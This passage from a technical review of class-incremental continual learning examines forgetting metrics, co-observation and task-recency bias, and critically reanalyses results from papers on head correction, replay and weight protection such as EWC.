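A score near zero can still occur when accuracy on individual tasks has changed a lot, though, because the score pools the tasks. Suppose that after task 2 a network correctly classifies 40% of task 1 images and 80% of task 2 images, choosing among the classes of both tasks. After task 3, choosing among the same classes, it correctly classifies 62% and 58%. The average is 60% both times, so the measured forgetting is zero, although accuracy on task 2 has fallen by 22 points. Such shifts are likely when the head is biased towards the most recent task.

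A more serious problem is that cumulative forgetting first scores a set of classes after the last of them arrives, so it can't show whether the network lost useful features while learning those last classes. Suppose a network learns a feature for slit pupils while learning cats and dogs, then loses it while learning cows and horses. The score for task 1 doesn't fall, because the network can still tell cats from dogs by muzzle shape. The score for tasks 1 and 2 together starts after task 2, when the feature is already gone. Cumulative forgetting is therefore zero, as it would be if the feature had never formed. A low value shows only that the network doesn't get worse at separating a set of classes after it has learned all of them.

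A flat curve can also be a disappointing result. When the buffer held all the data, cumulative accuracy on the early tasks rose as later tasks arrived, because the new classes improved the features for the old ones. This improvement did not occur with the small buffer, and a measure of lost accuracy does not show its absence.

### Remove forgetting and see what is missing

Another approach is to use a method that rules out forgetting and measure what is still missing. Hess and colleagues did this in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (August 2026) with their method of saved copies, which lets a probe use the features from every round. If the result still falls short of a network trained on everything together, forgetting can't be the reason.

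They expected a shortfall because of simplicity bias. A more general feature might serve all parts of the data, but no single part requires it. Keeping every copy doesn't help if none contains the feature.

In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, task 1 was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and task 2 was to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9) in noisy images. The final test was to tell odd from even in noisy images, which combines the labels of task 1 with the noise of task 2. The saved copies did better than fine-tuning, so forgetting caused some of the fine-tuned network's shortfall. Joint training did better still. The copies contained features for parity and features that cope with noise, but no copy had learned to recognise parity in noisy images.

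In the main experiments, Hess and colleagues randomly divided CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, into four equal chunks each. Every chunk contains all the classes, so this is not class-incremental learning. They chose it as a hard case for their hypothesis because the chunks differ only in which images they contain. Besides ordinary joint training, they included an incremental joint network, which continues training on all the chunks so far whenever a new one arrives. Like the sequential networks, it may gradually lose some of its ability to learn (loss of plasticity), so it is a fairer reference for them than ordinary joint training. All these networks trained for the same number of steps per chunk.

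The table gives the percentage accuracy of a linear probe after the fourth chunk. The last two columns are for Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, which both learn from ImageNet-100 without labels. I-JEPA trains a Vision Transformer to predict the features of hidden parts of an image.

| Training | CIFAR-100, labels | ImageNet-100, labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64.64 | 78.27 | 69.25 | 53.83 |
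| Saved copies | 70.39 | 80.55 | 71.25 | 59.82 |
| Saved copies, compressed | 70.25 | 80.57 | 71.53 | 58.83 |
| Incremental joint | 74.29 | 82.75 | 73.50 | 62.64 |
| Joint from the start | 75.18 | 83.68 | 76.42 | 69.35 |

On CIFAR-100, saving the copies recovers 5.8 of the 9.7 points between fine-tuning and incremental joint training. Hess and colleagues attribute the other 3.9 to the lack of co-observation. On ImageNet-100, the two parts are almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.2 points. Hess and colleagues measure lost plasticity as the difference between the last two rows. This difference is small with labels but reaches 6.7 points for I-JEPA.

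They checked several other explanations for the gap. With labels, compressing the joined features to the length of a single network's features changed almost nothing. The probe's accuracy on the training images of earlier chunks never fell as copies were added. The gap also remained when they divided ImageNet-100 into 8 or 12 chunks.

The copies might also be at a disadvantage because they come from a network that forgets between rounds. The network starts each round with damaged features and may learn less than it could. Hess and colleagues tested this by making a second set of copies from networks trained with distillation, which forget less. These copies were no better when training used labels and only slightly better when it used Barlow Twins, so poor starting points explain little of the gap.

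One of the paper's results suggests that the saved copies are not a strict upper limit for training on separate chunks. CaSSLe, a distillation method for networks that learn without labels, reached 72.07% with Barlow Twins, using a single network and no stored old images. That is 0.8 points above the saved copies and 0.5 above the compressed ones. At least in the Barlow Twins column, a better method can recover part of the difference attributed to co-observation.

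Replay can partly restore co-observation. On ImageNet-100 with labels, keeping 1,250 images from each earlier chunk gave 79.4%, keeping 6,250 matched the saved copies, and keeping 12,500 gave 81.3%. The largest buffer closed about a third of the gap to incremental joint training. It also outperformed the saved copies, which forget nothing, and this is hard to explain if replay only prevents forgetting.

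Every chunk of CIFAR-100 contains 125 images of each of the 100 classes, so each copy was trained to distinguish every class from every other. The copies lack only what a network learns from 50,000 images and not from 12,500, and some of that is the ordinary benefit of a larger training set. The study therefore shows that separate training does worse than joint training even when every copy sees all the classes. Separating the classes too, as when cats and cows are in different tasks, would probably widen the gap, but the experiment does not measure by how much.

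### Revisiting tasks without mixing them

In *CroMo-Mixup*, Mushtaq, Yaldiz and colleagues (2024) prevented forgetting without ever putting classes from different tasks in the same batch. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and cycled through them, switching tasks after every training step so that the network had no time to forget any of them. For comparison, they trained the same network on batches drawn at random from all 100 classes.

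Four methods that learn without labels were each tested by then training a linear probe on all the classes. Keeping the tasks in separate batches lowered the probe's accuracy by 4% or more with every method. The probe placed noticeably fewer images in the right task, but within the right task it chose the class about as well as it did when the tasks weren't separated.

In a control where each of the ten portions contained images of all 100 classes, separate batches did no harm. The drop therefore depends on which classes appear together, not on switching between small portions of data.

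Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a lack of contrast. SimCLR, one of the four methods, learns by pushing an image's features away from those of the other images in the batch. If a cat never shares a batch with a cow, nothing pushes their features apart. This explanation fits SimCLR well but not BYOL, another of the four, which only pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same image. BYOL's accuracy dropped too, so missing contrasts within the batch can't be the whole explanation.

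The separate batches made no difference when the networks were trained with labels. This is the most relevant result for ordinary class-incremental learning, and it limits what the unlabelled results imply. A supervised network can learn to tell cats from cows without having both in the same batch, because its head has a weight vector for "cow" and the loss lowers the cow score for every cat image. The weight vector can replace the missing cow images as long as cows return often enough to keep it accurate. Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that supervised networks may confuse tasks only when they also forget.

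That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which measured accuracy on the training images. A supervised network can fit those almost perfectly with quite different sets of features, so the two networks might still have differed on new images. In real class-incremental learning, images of cows also do not return, except through a replay buffer, and during task 1 there isn't yet a useful weight vector for "cow" to push against. The experiment shows that classes from different tasks don't have to appear in the same step to be separated, but it does not show that a supervised network could learn to separate them without ever returning to the earlier task.

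After ordinary sequential fine-tuning with Barlow Twins on ten tasks, their probe assigned 55.6% of test images to the right task and, of those, 92.0% to the right class. The product of the two is its overall accuracy, 51.1%. Joint training reached 70.0% overall, so it must have assigned at least 70.0% of images to the right task. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from confusing tasks, which agrees with the earlier calculation that features sufficient within every task can lack only information about the task. Unlike in the revisiting experiment, though, some of this shortfall may come from forgetting.

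### When a similar class arrives

In experiments on text, Wang and colleagues found that most drops of more than ten points in a relation's F1 score coincide with the arrival of one of the five relations most similar to it. The table shows their results on two datasets, FewRel and TACRED, for the two replay methods they tested, EMAR and RP-CRE.

| Dataset | Method | Sharp drops | With a similar relation in the new task |
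|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | EMAR | 666 | 92% |
| FewRel | RP-CRE | 781 | 88% |
| TACRED | EMAR | 766 | 90% |
| TACRED | RP-CRE | 949 | 81% |

Given the chance rate of a little over 40%, the figures imply that a sharp drop was roughly 6 to 16 times as likely in a task with a similar relation as in one without. Forgetting can't have produced the similarity, because it was measured using BERT, the pretrained language model underlying both methods, before any training on the relations.

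The relation "mother" is a typical case. Over 90% of its sharp drops came in tasks that contained "spouse", the relation most similar to it. Wang and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of both relations after EMAR had learned "mother" but before it was trained on "spouse", and the two groups were already mixed together. When EMAR was then trained on "spouse", the F1 score for "mother" fell by 14 points. The vectors were mixed before this drop, as we would expect if the network had never learned to tell the two relations apart.

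But similar relations are harder for any network to tell apart. Wang and colleagues sorted the FewRel relations into three equal groups by how similar each is to its nearest neighbour, and compared the F1 scores of EMAR and joint training in each group.

| Similarity to the nearest relation | Joint training | EMAR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95.0 | 91.2 | 3.8 |
| Medium | 90.8 | 83.3 | 7.5 |
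| High | 84.0 | 75.3 | 8.7 |

EMAR scores 15.9 points lower on the most similar relations than on the least similar ones, while joint training scores 11.0 points lower, so the gap between the two methods is 4.9 points wider on the most similar relations. This pattern disappears when scores are measured by their distance from a perfect score. EMAR's shortfall is 1.8 times that of joint training in the first two groups and 1.5 times in the third. Sequential training makes similar relations harder to distinguish, but these figures don't show that it harms them disproportionately.

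Wang and colleagues also grouped the relations by how much the network forgot them, and the gap to joint training then grew much more steeply, from 2.0 to 11.7 points. This grouping exaggerates the effect because it selects relations on which EMAR did badly, and those poor results also widen the gap.

Similarity is a weaker guide in images. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) studied why some old classes are forgotten more than others even when the buffer holds the same share of each. Before each new task, they measured how strongly the network's output for each old class responded to the new images, and compared this with how much accuracy the class later lost. On CIFAR-100, the rank correlation was 0.63 for the second task and 0.39 for the third. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 0.45 and 0.26.

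Three measurements of the head's gradients during training predicted the ranking much better, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 to 0.74 on Tiny ImageNet. The most informative was the difference between the gradient from a class's stored images and the gradient its full training set would give. These measurements have an advantage because they are taken during training, and a correlation doesn't establish a cause. Still, they suggest that how badly a class is forgotten depends heavily on how well a few stored images represent it, and not only on whether a similar class arrives later.

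### A test before any forgetting

Wang and colleagues' retrieval test is the most direct attempt to detect a feature that was never learned. For a relation that had suffered a sharp drop, they built a new task containing that relation and seven others chosen at random (three on TACRED), and trained the network on this task alone. They tested the network before it learned anything else, so it couldn't have forgotten anything. They averaged the feature vectors of the relation's sentences, then ranked every sentence in the full test set, which covers all the relations, by how close its vector was to that average. On FewRel, the score is the share of the 100 closest sentences that express the relation.

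The table gives this precision in per cent, with the relations grouped by how much they suffered in the ordinary runs.

| Dataset | Training | Little forgotten | Medium | Most forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | EMAR | 95.6 | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| FewRel | RP-CRE | 94.7 | 75.7 | 51.6 |
| FewRel | Joint | 99.7 | 95.6 | 86.8 |
| TACRED | EMAR | 69.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 |
| TACRED | RP-CRE | 75.3 | 48.5 | 36.6 |
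| TACRED | Joint | 94.0 | 84.2 | 68.9 |

For the most forgotten relations on FewRel, about half of the sentences that the network placed closest expressed a different relation. Joint training also did worse on this group, so part of the decline is due to the relations being hard. But its precision fell by 13 points from the first group to the last, while EMAR's fell by 46. This is much stronger evidence than the timing of the drops, because the weakness was measured before any later task could have caused it.

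Two details of the design probably make the gap look larger than it would be in a normal run. Wang and colleagues chose the other seven relations from those whose accuracy never dropped sharply, which tend not to closely resemble other relations. The artificial task is therefore easier than many real ones and requires the network to learn fewer fine distinctions. On FewRel, the joint network also trained on about ten times as many sentences, so it would probably have had better features even without the extra contrasts.

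Low retrieval precision doesn't prove that the features lack the information, either. The ranking uses the whole feature vector, so a cue that separates "mother" from "spouse" may be present but too weak to affect it. A linear probe could give such a cue a large weight. BERT already encodes a great deal about family relations before training on the first task. Running the retrieval test and a probe on BERT at that point would have shown whether training on the easy task failed to strengthen the useful features or suppressed them.

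### Measuring the missing information

The derivation in InfoCL predicts that features learned one task at a time contain less information than jointly trained ones, and Song and colleagues tried to measure this directly. They estimated how much information the features contain about the input, $I(X_1;Z_1)$, on the test sentences of task 1 right after the network learned that task, so that later training could not affect the result. They also estimated the information about the class, $I(Z;Y)$, on the final test set with all the classes. CRL and CRECL are two other replay methods. The figures are for FewRel, and the paper gives no units or error ranges.

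| Training | $I(X_1;Z_1)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 2.42 | 2.45 | |
| RP-CRE | 2.08 | 2.21 | 82.8 |
| CRL | 2.12 | 2.18 | 83.1 |
| CRECL | 2.20 | 2.31 | 82.7 |

Both estimates are lower for every sequential method than for joint training, as the derivation predicts. The same holds on MAVEN, a dataset of event descriptions, where $I(X_1;Z_1)$ is 3.01 to 3.15 for the sequential methods and 3.50 for joint training.

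The estimates come from MINE, a method that trains a small neural network to find a lower bound on mutual information. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that under some conditions the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true value. They also found that existing estimators violate basic rules, such as that processing a variable can't add information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports that current neural estimators still have high variance and need very large samples. Without error ranges, we can't tell whether differences of 0.2 to 0.3 exceed the noise.

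The size of the estimates can be checked against accuracy. Wang and colleagues' jointly trained network had an average F1 score of about 90% on FewRel, which has 80 equally common relations. Take 90% as the accuracy. Once we know the network's answer, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 bits about whether it is right, plus, in the 10% of cases where it is wrong, the uncertainty among the 79 other relations. Therefore

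$$I(Z;Y) \ge \log_2 80 - (0.47 + 0.1 \log_2 79) \approx 5.2 \text{ bits}.$$

This is about 3.6 in natural units, the other common choice. The estimate of 2.45 is too low in either unit, and the error is far larger than the differences between the methods. The ordering could still be right if the error were the same for every network, but nothing guarantees that.

The estimate of $I(X_1;Z_1)$ has a further problem. Task 1 has 1,120 test sentences. If a network gives each sentence its own feature vector, however close together the vectors are, the features identify the sentence exactly and contain $\log_2 1120$ bits (about 10.1) about this test set. This would be true of both the joint and sequential networks, so a difference between their estimates more likely reflects how tightly the vectors cluster. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion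 about estimates made with added noise, which it interprets as measures of geometric compression.

The comparison would be hard to interpret even with a perfect estimator, because when Song and colleagues measured $I(X_1;Z_1)$, the joint network had to tell 80 relations apart and the sequential ones only 8. We would expect the extra relations to produce richer features in joint training whether or not the sequential networks discarded anything. Such a difference would fit the broad claim that a network learns the features it needs to predict its labels, but it wouldn't specifically support compression as the cause. A fairer control would train one network on 8 relations and another on 80, with the same number of sentences, and compare both with BERT before training.

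Neither quantity isolates cross-task features. $I(X_1;Z_1)$ counts every detail of the input, including details that are useless for any class. $I(Z;Y)$ covers all the classes, but Song and colleagues measured it after the last task, when the features could already have been damaged. Higher estimates of $I(Z;Y)$ also don't correspond to better results among the three sequential methods. CRECL has the highest estimate and the lowest final accuracy on both datasets, though the accuracies differ by less than half a point.

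## What else makes accuracy fall?

A network can lose most of its accuracy even when its features separate every class, because training on new classes also biases the head towards those classes. This task-recency bias follows directly from the gradient of the loss.

### A push that nothing reverses

The score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot f(x)$ and its cross-entropy gradient is $p(c \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[c=y]$, so a training step of size $\eta$ on image $x$ changes the weight vector by

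$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[c=y] - p(c \mid x)\big)\, f(x).$$

If $c$ is the correct class, the step adds some of the image's features to $w_c$. Otherwise it subtracts some. When the training data contain only new classes, an old class is never the correct one, so every step subtracts. With fixed features, the old class's score on any other image $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta o_c(x') = -\eta\, p(c \mid x)\, f(x) \cdot f(x').$$

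Most image classifiers apply a ReLU before the head, so their features are never negative, and the dot product of two images' features is positive whenever the images share an active feature. Training on a new image therefore lowers the old class's score on almost every image, including images of the old class. In joint training, images of the old class would raise the score again.

Suppose an old class has the weight vector (1, 0), a new class has (0, 0), and an image of the new class has the features (1, 1). The image scores 1 for the old class and 0 for the new one, which gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. One gradient step of size 1 changes the old weights to (0.269, −0.731) and the new weights to (0.731, 0.731).

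Before this step, an old image with features (1, 0.2) scored 1 for its own class and 0 for the new one. Now it scores about 0.12 and 0.88, so the network misclassifies it even though its features haven't changed. A second step on the same new image would still subtract, but less, because the old class's probability on that image has dropped to 0.13.

Masana and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. When they froze the feature extractor after task 1 and trained only the head, final accuracy was 5.3%, lower than the 7.9% for fine-tuning. When they also stopped updating the head's weights for old classes, accuracy rose to 14.4%. The features were frozen in both cases, so the 9-point difference comes from the head. Both results with frozen features are low partly because features learned from ten classes are a poor basis for recognising the other ninety.

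A replay buffer usually holds too few old images to balance the training data. If 2,000 stored images cover 80 old classes, each old class has 25 images, while each new class has 500. When an image fits an old class and a new class equally well, a head that estimates probabilities correctly for this mixture will favour the new class by 20 to 1, a difference of $\log 20$, or about 3.0, in their scores. The test set has the same number of images for each class, so this bias only causes errors.

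*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) counted such errors on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored images. After the last task, the network misclassified 314 of the 2,000 test images from new classes and 5,360 of the 8,000 from old ones. It assigned 4,027 of those 5,360 to one of the 20 newest classes. The head's weight vectors had all been about equally long after task 1, but those for new classes were now much longer than those for old classes.

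### Correcting the head

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, corrected the bias with two numbers. Their method, BiC, leaves the scores of old classes alone and replaces each new class's score $o_c$ with

$$q_c = \alpha\, o_c + \beta.$$

It fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small validation set with equal numbers of images per class, while the rest of the network stays frozen. In the worked example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1.3$ would be enough to correct the old image's classification. The old image would score 0.12 for its own class and −0.42 for the new one. The new image would still be classified correctly, with 0.16 for its own class and −0.46 for the old one.

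Few images are stored, and any set aside for validation can't be used to train the features. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 51.2% when they set aside four tenths of the stored images instead of one tenth.

Zhao and colleagues' method, weight aligning, needs no validation set. It multiplies the weight vectors of new classes by

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean length of the old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{mean length of the new classes' weight vectors}}.$$

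This alone doesn't correct the old image's classification in the example. The two vectors have lengths of 0.78 and 1.03, so $\gamma$ is 0.75, and the image still scores 0.66 for the new class and 0.12 for its own. This is because most of the old vector's length comes from its negative entry, which lowers scores. Zhao and colleagues noticed this problem and restricted the head's weights to positive values during training. Setting the negative entry, −0.731, to zero in the example reduces $\gamma$ to 0.26. The old image then scores 0.27 for its own class and 0.23 for the new one, while the new image scores 0.27 for the old class and 0.38 for its own, so both are classified correctly.

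A cosine head scores a class by the angle between the image's feature vector and the class's weight vector, ignoring their lengths. This removes the advantage of long weight vectors, but it can't undo a change in their direction. In the example, the old class's weight vector has turned so far that the old image's cosine is 0.15 with its own class and 0.83 with the new one.

Another approach is balanced tuning, which trains the network a little longer on equal numbers of images from every class. Masana and colleagues warn that the network can overfit to the stored images. They also describe a method that records the network's average output for each class when it first learns that class. Whenever the network then predicts a new class, the method uses these records to raise the old classes' probabilities. In their comparison, methods that explicitly addressed the bias did better than those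 that did not.

The table shows the final accuracy, in per cent, that the corrections achieved on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. "Correction" means BiC in the Wu column and weight aligning in the Zhao column.

| Training | Wu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| Replay and correction | | 50.8 |
| Replay and distillation | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Replay, distillation and correction | 56.7 | 59.2 |
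| Replay and distillation, head retrained on all data | 60.9 | |
| Joint training | | 70.1 |

Distillation seems useless until the head is corrected, and Zhao and colleagues' error counts show why. Distillation reduced the number of old images confused with other old classes from 1,333 to 1,012 but raised the number assigned to new classes from 4,027 to 4,314. The distillation loss compares outputs for old classes only, so it doesn't penalise a high score for a new class. If cats and dogs are old classes and cows are a new one, a network can get better at telling cats from dogs while still classifying both as cows.

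A correction with two numbers per task recovered about 16 of the 21 points that Wu and colleagues gained by retraining the head on all the data. In this setting, most of the head's error therefore came from a simple preference for new classes. Even the retrained head scored about nine points below Zhao and colleagues' jointly trained network, which had the same number of layers. This gap is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost because of the features, since the figures come from separate implementations. Wu and colleagues also attribute the remaining gap to the feature layers.

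Forcing the weight vectors to have equal length during training gave a final accuracy of 46.0%, while correcting them after training gave 59.2%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that constraining the head shifts the bias into the feature extractor, where it is harder to correct because all classes share those layers.

BiC needs stored images of old classes for its validation set. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) adapts it to work without them. Average scores varied with the task in which a class was learned, so this version gives each earlier task its own correction as well.

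### How much does each cause contribute?

Masana and colleagues list four causes of forgetting in class-incremental learning:

- **Weight drift:** training on a new task changes weights that mattered for old ones.
- **Activation drift:** these changes alter the network's internal activations and its output.
- **Inter-task confusion:** the network never trains on classes from different tasks together, so its weights cannot separate them optimally.
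- **Task-recency bias:** scores learned in separate rounds aren't comparable, and the newest classes usually score too high.

Weight drift and activation drift largely describe the same process. The distinction is useful because some remedies restrict changes to the weights, while others let the weights change as long as the activations stay similar.

In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2021) reduce the list to three causes and try to measure each. Intra-phase forgetting means the features get worse at separating classes within an old task. Inter-phase confusion means the features are poor at separating classes from different tasks. Classifier deviation means the features have moved and the old head no longer fits them. Classifier deviation and task-recency bias are both forms of readout misalignment, but the worked example shows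 that recency bias can arise even when the features don't move.

They trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and attributed each gain in final accuracy to one cause.

| Network | Final accuracy (%) | Gain | Cause that Ni and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.5 | | |
| Distillation | 28.2 | 18.7 | Intra-phase forgetting |
| Distillation, head retrained on all data | 47.2 | 19.0 | Classifier deviation |
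| Joint training | 77.4 | 30.2 | Inter-phase confusion |

Confusion between tasks accounts for the largest share of the fall in accuracy. Linear probes support this. With distillation, a probe's accuracy on task 1 was 84.1% at first and 84.3% at the end, whereas with fine-tuning it fell to 66.8%. At the end of training, the distilled features separated the classes within each task about as well as joint training did, but did much worse on all 100 classes together.

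The exact division into 18.7, 19.0 and 30.2 points is less reliable. Distillation preserves the network's outputs, so it protects the old head's fit to the features as well as the features themselves. The order of the steps also matters, because the gain from one remedy can depend on which others are already in place. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, distillation alone lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and weight aligning alone raised it by 7.5, but together they raised it by 15.9.

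We also can't tell from the 30.2-point gap whether the missing features were never learned. Probes within each task can miss the loss of a feature such as slit pupils, and that loss would then count as inter-phase confusion. The size of the gap depends on the setting too. It was only about nine points in the experiments with five tasks and 2,000 stored images, where replay let the networks contrast some old and new classes.

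Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, looked for the same causes in networks that label every pixel of an image. Their network learned 15 classes and then five more. They fed activations from the updated network into the later layers of the old one to see how much its features had changed. With two methods that protect important weights, activations from the deeper encoder layers still gave about 90% of the original score on old classes, compared with 30% after fine-tuning. The updated networks' own scores were about half those of joint training, largely because their final layers were biased towards the background class.

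Part of this bias comes from the labels. Images for the new task often contain old objects, but their pixels are labelled "background", so training teaches the network to stop recognising them. Removing these pixels raised the two methods' scores on old classes from about 30 to 35 out of 100. The networks also confused classes that look alike, mistaking buses and cars for trains, and cows and horses for sheep. Kalb and Beyerer conclude that without replay, or old classes reappearing in new images, the network doesn't learn features that separate similar-looking classes.

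### Finding the right task

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, start from the division into finding the right task and picking the right class within it. Taking logarithms turns the product $p(t \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, t)$ into a sum, so for the correct class $c$ in task $t$, the loss is

$$-\log p(c \mid x) = -\log p(c \mid x, t) - \log p(t \mid x).$$

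Neither term on the right can be negative, so the total is small exactly when both terms are small. This is why Kim and colleagues call good classification within tasks and good task identification necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

They also prove that task identification is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a network was trained on. If each task has a good detector, comparing the detectors' outputs identifies the task.

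But small errors add up when there are many tasks. Suppose each wrong detector independently has a 5% chance of scoring an image higher than the right detector does. With ten tasks, the right detector scores highest in $0.95^9$, or 63%, of cases. With twenty, it scores highest in $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. Final accuracy can't exceed these figures, even if the network classifies perfectly within every task. If it is right 90% of the time within tasks, final accuracy drops to 57% and 34%.

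Kim and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. They combined HAT with CSI, a technique for out-of-distribution detection. HAT uses masks to protect the parts of a network that earlier tasks rely on, so it forgets almost nothing. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent.

| Method | Tasks | Task known | All 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 10 | 84.0 | 41.1 |
| HAT | 20 | 85.0 | 25.6 |
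| HAT with CSI | 10 | 92.0 | 63.3 |
| HAT with CSI | 20 | 94.3 | 54.6 |

With ten tasks, HAT classifies 41.1% of images correctly, or 84.0% when it is told the task. It must therefore place at least 41.1% of images in the right task, and at most 49% (41.1 / 84.0) if the images it places correctly are no harder than average to classify within their task. In that case, perfect classification within tasks would raise its accuracy to at most 49%, whereas perfect task identification would raise it to 84%.

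A detector needs cross-task features to recognise that a cat doesn't belong to the task with cows and horses. Kim and colleagues suggest that training with cross-entropy captures only some of the useful features, and that the missing ones may be needed to recognise images from outside the task. CSI adds contrasts to each task by treating rotated copies of its images as negative examples. The large improvement fits this explanation, but richer features may not account for all of it. CSI also combines several predictions for each image, and it improved accuracy within tasks.

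Task identification can also fail because scores aren't comparable across tasks. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a small number of stored images to fit a scale and an offset for each task's outputs. The accuracy of HAT with CSI rose only from 63.3% to 65.2% with ten tasks and from 54.6% to 58.0% with twenty, so rescaling each task's scores can't fix most of the method's errors.

Kim and colleagues measured how often each task's detector ranks an image from its own task above one from another task. Learning without Forgetting scored 88.3%, the best of the nine methods they compared this way, yet its final accuracy was only 45.3%. Softening its outputs lowered the ranking score to 87.1% but raised accuracy to 51.8%. They attribute this to a strong bias towards later tasks. The ranking score misses such a bias because it evaluates each detector separately, and a detector can rank images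 well even if all its scores are too high. Poor task identification therefore does not prove that cross-task features are missing.

An ordinary detector also doesn't use information about the other tasks the network has learned. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that stored images and previously learned tasks allow a better test. Their method uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well an image fits one task with how well it fits the alternatives. For example, an image of a cat might fit a task with farm animals fairly well, but fit the task with cats and dogs much better.

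### Why do some old classes suffer more than others?

Training on new images lowers an old class's scores more when the new images are similar to that class. If the new image in the worked example had the features (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the model would initially give it a probability of 0.5 of belonging to the old class, and its features would overlap with the old image's by only 0.2. The old image's score for its own class would fall by 0.1 instead of 0.88.

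Xu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, found that some old classes lose more accuracy than others, even when they were learned together and have equally many stored images. They trained networks on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, then added the rest in groups of ten, five or two, using four replay methods. Before training a network on new classes, they showed it images of those classes and measured the average score it gave each old class. This score correlated at about 0.6 with the fraction of accuracy that the old class later lost. Pushing the features of new classes away from those of similar old classes improved existing methods by up to 2.56%.

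To test how general the effect is, Tamajo and colleagues sampled 1,200 training rounds on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, varying the order of the classes, the number added per round and the share of images stored. On average, the fraction of accuracy lost was 0.59 to 0.71 higher for the worst-affected class than for the least-affected class. The more forgotten half of the classes lost about a quarter more of their original accuracy than the other half. In 12% of the rounds, at least one old class improved slightly.

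Measurements of the head's gradients during training predicted the ranking of classes better than Xu and colleagues' similarity score did. For these measurements, Tamajo and colleagues split the gradient from a class's stored images into two parts:

$$g_{\text{stored}} = g_{\text{full}} + b,$$

where $g_{\text{full}}$ is the gradient that all its original training images would give and $b$ is the error from storing only some of them. A gradient $v$ interferes with the class to the extent that it points against $g_{\text{full}}$:

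$$\text{interference} = -\frac{v \cdot g_{\text{full}}}{\lVert g_{\text{full}} \rVert}.$$

They added this up over a round of training for three sources: the error $b$ from the class's own stored images, the errors from other old classes' stored images, and the gradient that new images produce on the class's own head weights (the push derived earlier). The table shows each source's rank correlation with forgetting.

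| Source of interference | CIFAR-100, task 2 | CIFAR-100, task 3 | Tiny ImageNet, task 2 | Tiny ImageNet, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own stored images | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| New images | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Other classes' stored images | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The new images seem to matter partly through the stored ones. Once Tamajo and colleagues controlled for the other two sources, the correlation for new images fell to between 0.13 and 0.30. They then repeated some rounds with the same stored images, starting weights and random seed, but different new classes. When the new classes interfered more with an old class, the error from that class's stored images tended to cause more interference too, with average correlations of 0.40 to 0.76. How well a set of stored images represents a class can therefore depend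 on which new classes are learned alongside it.

These measurements cover only the head, because computing the gradients for the whole network throughout training would take too long. They don't show whether the worst-affected classes had also lost their features. Testing that would require a linear probe for each class. Tamajo and colleagues suggest storing more images of vulnerable classes, but the images have to be chosen before the next classes are known.

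## What do protecting old knowledge and replaying old examples repair?

Correcting the head can only make better use of the features a network still has. Preserving old features while the network learns new classes requires other methods. Some limit how much training can change the old network, and others keep training it on a few old images.

### Protecting the weights

The best-known method of the first kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task 1, EWC records the value $\theta_i^*$ of every weight in the network and estimates its importance $F_i$. During task 2, it minimises

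$$L(\theta) = L_2(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $L_2$ is the ordinary loss on task 2 and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and $F_i$ is the spring's stiffness. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 4, and 0.00125 if its importance is 0.01. Large networks can solve a task with many different sets of weights, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect a good solution for task 2 to lie close to the one for task 1.

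The importance values come from the Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_y p(y \mid x) \Big( \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \Big)^2 \Big].$$

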